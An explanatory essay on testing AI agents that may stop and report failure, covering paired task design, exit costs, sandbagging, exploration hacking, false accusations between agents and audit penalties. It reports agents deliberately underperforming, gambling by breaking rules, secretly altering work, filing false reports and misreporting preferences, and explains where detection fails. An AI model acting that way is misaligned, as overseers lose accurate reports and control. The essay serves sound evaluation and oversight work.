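A designer who adds a safe exit needs to know how often agents take it on tasks they could have finished. This requires knowing which tasks were solvable, not just how often agents stopped. The most reliable way to know is to build tasks in pairs that differ in one detail, so that an agent can finish one version honestly but not the other.

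The designer starts with a solvable task and runs a known solution to confirm that it works. The designer then makes a second version with one change, such as a missing file or a test that contradicts the instructions, and checks that the task can no longer be solved legitimately. The agent attempts each version several times, in separate runs, with and without the exit. Each run falls into one cell of this table.

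| What the agent did | Solvable version | Impossible version |
|---|---|---|
| Worked within the rules and passed | Honest success | Cannot happen |
| Stopped and reported | False stop | Correct stop |
| Broke a rule or used a trick | Gamble | Gamble |
| Failed without gambling or reporting | Honest failure | Silent failure |

A gamble counts even if it fails, so the designer has to search the logs for broken rules as well as read the scores. The designer can also use the logs to tell honest successes from gambles on the solvable version, where both can pass.

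Liu and colleagues built their 263 pairs in a similar way. A program replayed a scripted solution to each task the agent should do, and a language model then searched for reasons the changed version might still be doable. Three reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs well designed. An agent that ignores the task and declines at random with probability *p* gets both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

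A single score for each agent still doesn't show whether the agent is better at acting or at holding back. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 handled almost the same share of pairs correctly, but Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should do and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. A designer worried about false stops would look first at the 23.5% of tasks that Opus should have done but didn't do correctly, although some of those were probably failed attempts rather than stops.

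### What an exit costs and what it prevents

Suppose a company gives an agent 900 solvable tasks and 100 impossible ones, first without an exit and then with one.

| Result | Without an exit | With an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable: solved honestly | 720 | 675 |
| Solvable: stopped | 0 | 90 |
| Solvable: tried and failed | 180 | 135 |
| Impossible: gambled | 90 | 10 |
| Impossible: stopped | 0 | 90 |
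| Impossible: failed without gambling | 10 | 0 |

With the exit, the company loses 45 solved tasks and prevents 80 gambles. The exit is worth having if one gamble does more harm than losing about 0.56 of a solved task (45/80). Deleting a shared database easily does that much harm, but hardcoding an answer in a practice exercise may not.

The test counts half of the agent's 180 stops as false because those 90 tasks were solvable. This overstates the harm, since the agent would have failed at about half of those 90 tasks anyway. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of the 90 correct reports, which let someone repair the tasks, and the time people spend reading the 90 false ones.

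These results depend heavily on how many tasks are impossible. In the table below, only the mix of possible and impossible tasks changes, while the agent's behaviour on each kind stays the same.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Share of stops that are wrong | Cost of a gamble, in solved tasks, at which the exit breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 92% | 6.2 |

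Half the tasks in a paired test are impossible by design, so the test makes the exit look better than it will in ordinary work. The designer should measure the rates on the pairs and then apply them to a realistic mix of possible and impossible tasks.

Small losses are also hard to detect. A designer needs about 1,100 runs with the exit and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 80% to 75%. Running the same tasks both ways reduces the number somewhat.

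### Whether an exit makes agents lazy

The evidence so far is reassuring. In Gomez's experiment, every problem had a correct solution despite its faulty checker, so agents that gave up would have lowered the solve rate. The solve rate was 50.6% without any addition and 52.5% with both the policy and the reporting tool. The cost per run didn't change detectably either, although runs that ended early should have cost less. With the policy and the tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in 24 of its 45 runs, yet it solved 24 problems, compared with 25 without any addition. In ten of the runs with a report, it also submitted a correct program.

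With 360 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the solve rate runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.2. The exit could therefore have lowered the solve rate as much as the exit in the example above did, without Gomez noticing.

The reports were also accurate, with 153 of 154 naming the actual defect. An agent complaining at random could not have done that. But Gomez offered the tool only on problems with a known defect, so the experiment can't show how often agents would raise false alarms about sound ones. The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini 3.1 Pro. An appendix says that some of its reports concerned problems with no catalogued defect, but the main results count all 43 as naming the real defect.

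Matter included a solvable project as a control. Agents set it up in every graded run, and none reported failure on it. But each condition in the main experiment had only eight control runs, and zero false stops in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The project also came with a documented script that prepared it, so agents had little reason to think they were stuck.

A harder control would be a solvable task that looks impossible at first. Matter made three such tasks by removing a component from a real project while a copy was still available from a public source. SetupX, an existing system, recovered the component in all three, but it had no added option to stop and report. Repeating those tasks with that option would test whether agents still search for the component or report it missing after the first failed download.

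Both studies were short, and neither trained a model on an exit reward, so no habit of quitting could form. Their agents also had nothing to gain by lying about a failure. A developer who does reward exits should repeat the paired test throughout training, because the model can collapse into constant refusal within a few training steps. As the model improves, it will become able to finish some tasks that it was once right to abandon, so the developer should also test it on tasks that earlier versions gave up on.

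### Quitting from habit and failing on purpose

A high rate of false stops can have two causes. Training may have rewarded stopping too much, so the agent stops whenever a task resembles those where stopping was rewarded. Or the agent may be sandbagging, which means it deliberately underperforms on a task it can do, in this case because of what would follow from success.

To test whether an agent stops early out of habit or because of the consequences it expects, a designer can change the stated consequences and keep the task the same. If the agent stops on 10% of solvable tasks whatever it reads about the purpose of the test, habit is the more likely cause. If the rate rises to 40% when it reads that a high score will lead to restrictions, its decision to stop depends on the consequences. A designer can correct a habit by lowering the reward for stopping or by including more solvable tasks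 in training. Lowering the reward may do nothing if the agent has another reason to fail.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI models, describes two experiments that people often group together. In the first, experimenters told a model to give wrong answers when correct ones might provide dangerous information. The result shows that the model can hide knowledge when instructed, but not that it would do so on its own. In the second, experimenters gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and said that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to claiming failure strategically, although the experimenters supplied both the goal and the conflict.

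*Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says there is growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. Sandbagging is difficult to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which. The second team classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still no better than chance.

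Training worked much better as a remedy. A single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was holding back. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The first team had deliberately built underperformance into these models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes a training remedy with similar limits. It was tested only on artificial cases and short, single-step tasks, and it requires that the model cannot tell training from ordinary use.

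A model could also underperform during training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies models that avoid trying the behaviour that training is meant to reinforce. If a model trained with GRPO holds back in every attempt at a task, the group contains no successful attempt to show that the model gave up on a task it could do.

Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory loss or other impairments, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the idea to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so a model that scores near chance may still be underperforming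 on purpose. The test also needs answers to score, so a designer who wants to use it on an agent that reports failure would have to remove the option to report failure and require a best guess.

An agent with a low rate of false stops may still not be making an honest effort. Anthropic has found transcripts in which models that objected to a research task secretly altered the work instead of refusing or raising the problem. The designer therefore has to check finished work as well as abandoned tasks.

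### False reports about other agents

When agents share a system, an agent reporting a problem can blame another agent. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three competitive settings where agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services, or fished in the same lake. Each agent had rules to follow and could report others for breaking them. Half of the agents in each simulation were misaligned. In some simulations, the researchers had trained these agents on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to reporting. In others, they prompted the agents to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

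In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent from the competition. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, and honest agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Removing a rival that overfished left more fish for everyone else, so accurate reports benefited the agents that filed them. This suggests that the agents reported strategically and weren't just careless about accuracy.

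Ye and Steinhardt then compared several safeguards. Having a small language model check each report before any agent was removed helped in almost every case. Removing agents whose reports failed this check was the best defence against agents explicitly told to abuse the system. But this rule sometimes removed honest agents that had made mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random.

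The most dependable safeguard kept a reliability score for each reporter. If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the score is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Every agent starts with a score of 0.67. When *k* is 3, one rejected report lowers the score to 0.33 and a second lowers it to 0.17. An agent with ten confirmed and ten rejected reports has a score of 0.07, whereas counting both kinds equally would leave it at 0.52. Reports from agents with low scores carry less weight, but no agent is removed for filing a rejected report. This safeguard ranked first or second in 11 of 12 comparisons.

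These agents accused rivals and did not report failures of their own. An agent does both when it says it can't finish because another agent broke its files, and a designer should verify such a claim before acting against the accused. Agents in real systems also won't divide as neatly into good and bad as they did in the simulations.

Other simulations suggest that false claims don't require unusual training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied competing agents that ran businesses and had no instructions to deceive. It classified 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were low on stock, which fits the worry that agents in trouble are less honest. However, only one person checked the classifications.

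Whether agents gain from false reports also depends on the rules. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences and a procedure assigned them partners. When the procedure was open to manipulation, agents that understood it misreported their preferences and got better partners. Under a procedure that was harder to manipulate, misreporting often left them worse off. An option to stop and report failure is similarly open to manipulation if it rewards claims that nobody checks.

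### Auditing abandoned tasks

The most direct check on a failure report is to try the task again. The designer picks abandoned tasks at random and gives them to a person, another agent, or the same model with no option to give up and no access to the earlier transcript. An honest success shows that the task was solvable, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, especially after one attempt. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time, but only 41% of the time if the chance is 10%.

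If the agent said that the task was impossible, the designer should rerun it with the most capable agent available, because any agent's honest success disproves the claim. If the agent said only that it could not do the task itself, the designer should rerun the task with the same model, because a stronger agent's success doesn't show that the original agent could have done it.

Reports are easier to check if they include evidence. An agent that blames an unreachable server can give the exact request that failed, and an agent that blames contradictory tests can name two that expect different results from the same input. The checker should then reproduce the problem in a fresh copy of the task, as with reported flaws in tests. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) mentions tools that match each of an agent's claims to the action or evidence behind it. It also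 notes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents it supervises without verifying them. The evidence should therefore stay attached to the report so that the final reader can check the claims.

An agent can't prove in this way that a task was beyond its ability. A long list of failed attempts is some evidence of effort, but an agent can make attempts it expects to fail. Reports that cite no checkable obstacle should therefore be audited more often.

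Audits influence a trained agent only if they change its reward. Suppose the exit earns *e*, honest work is worth *w*, and the designer audits a share *a* of stops and charges a penalty *P* for each false one. A false stop is worth *e* − *aP*, so honest work is better when

*P* > (*e* − *w*) / *a*

A designer might need an exit reward of 0.3 to deter gambles, but still want the agent to attempt tasks on which honest work is worth 0.2. Giving up early on such a task gains the agent 0.1, so if 20% of stops are audited, the penalty for failing an audit must exceed 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If only 10% are audited, it must exceed 1. If a failed audit also cancels the exit reward, a penalty above 0.2 is enough at the 20% rate.

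These figures assume that an audit exposes every false stop it examines. If honest work is worth 0.2 because it succeeds one time in five, a single rerun by the same model will expose only a fifth of false stops, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.5. Fourteen reruns would expose about 96% and lower the required penalty to about 0.52. During training, it takes less compute to include tasks with known solutions, where the grader can recognise a false stop without rerunning anything.

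A large penalty can also hurt honest agents. Suppose an agent has no honest way to finish and reports this, but a stronger model succeeds in half of the audits. With a penalty of 1 and a 20% audit rate for stops, the exit is worth 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a gamble is worth 0.25, the penalty has made gambling the better choice again. The penalty should therefore apply to false claims, such as "this task is impossible" or "the server is down", and not to an honest admission that the agent couldn't do the task. If agents keep an identity across tasks, a penalty that starts small and grows with each false claim would protect those that make an occasional mistake, as the reliability score does for reporters.

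### When nobody else can do the task

Rerunning a task exposes a false claim of failure only if some model or person can do the task. If every other model and person fails, an agent that held back looks the same as one that tried and failed. The chance of catching it is then zero, so no penalty can deter it. Testers who measure the dangerous abilities of the most capable model are often in this position. Rerunning the same model doesn't help if it holds back every time, and the training method that Taylor and colleagues found to fix this needs a correct demonstration, which someone has to produce.

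Designers can sometimes get around this by building a task backwards from its solution. A designer who hides a flaw in a large program knows where it is, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. They can also multiply two very large prime numbers and know the factors, even if nobody could recover them from the product. The designer can then be certain that a solution exists, but not that the agent was able to find it.

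Related tasks offer weaker evidence. If a model solves hard problems but reports failure on easier ones of the same kind, it may be holding back, although language models often have uneven abilities. A designer can also divide the task into parts that other agents can do and check whether the model fails at those. For a problem that nobody can solve, divide or construct from a known answer, such as an open research question, the designer has little evidence beyond the agent's own report. A decision that depends on what the agent can't do, such as whether to release it with fewer safeguards, shouldn't rest on that report alone.
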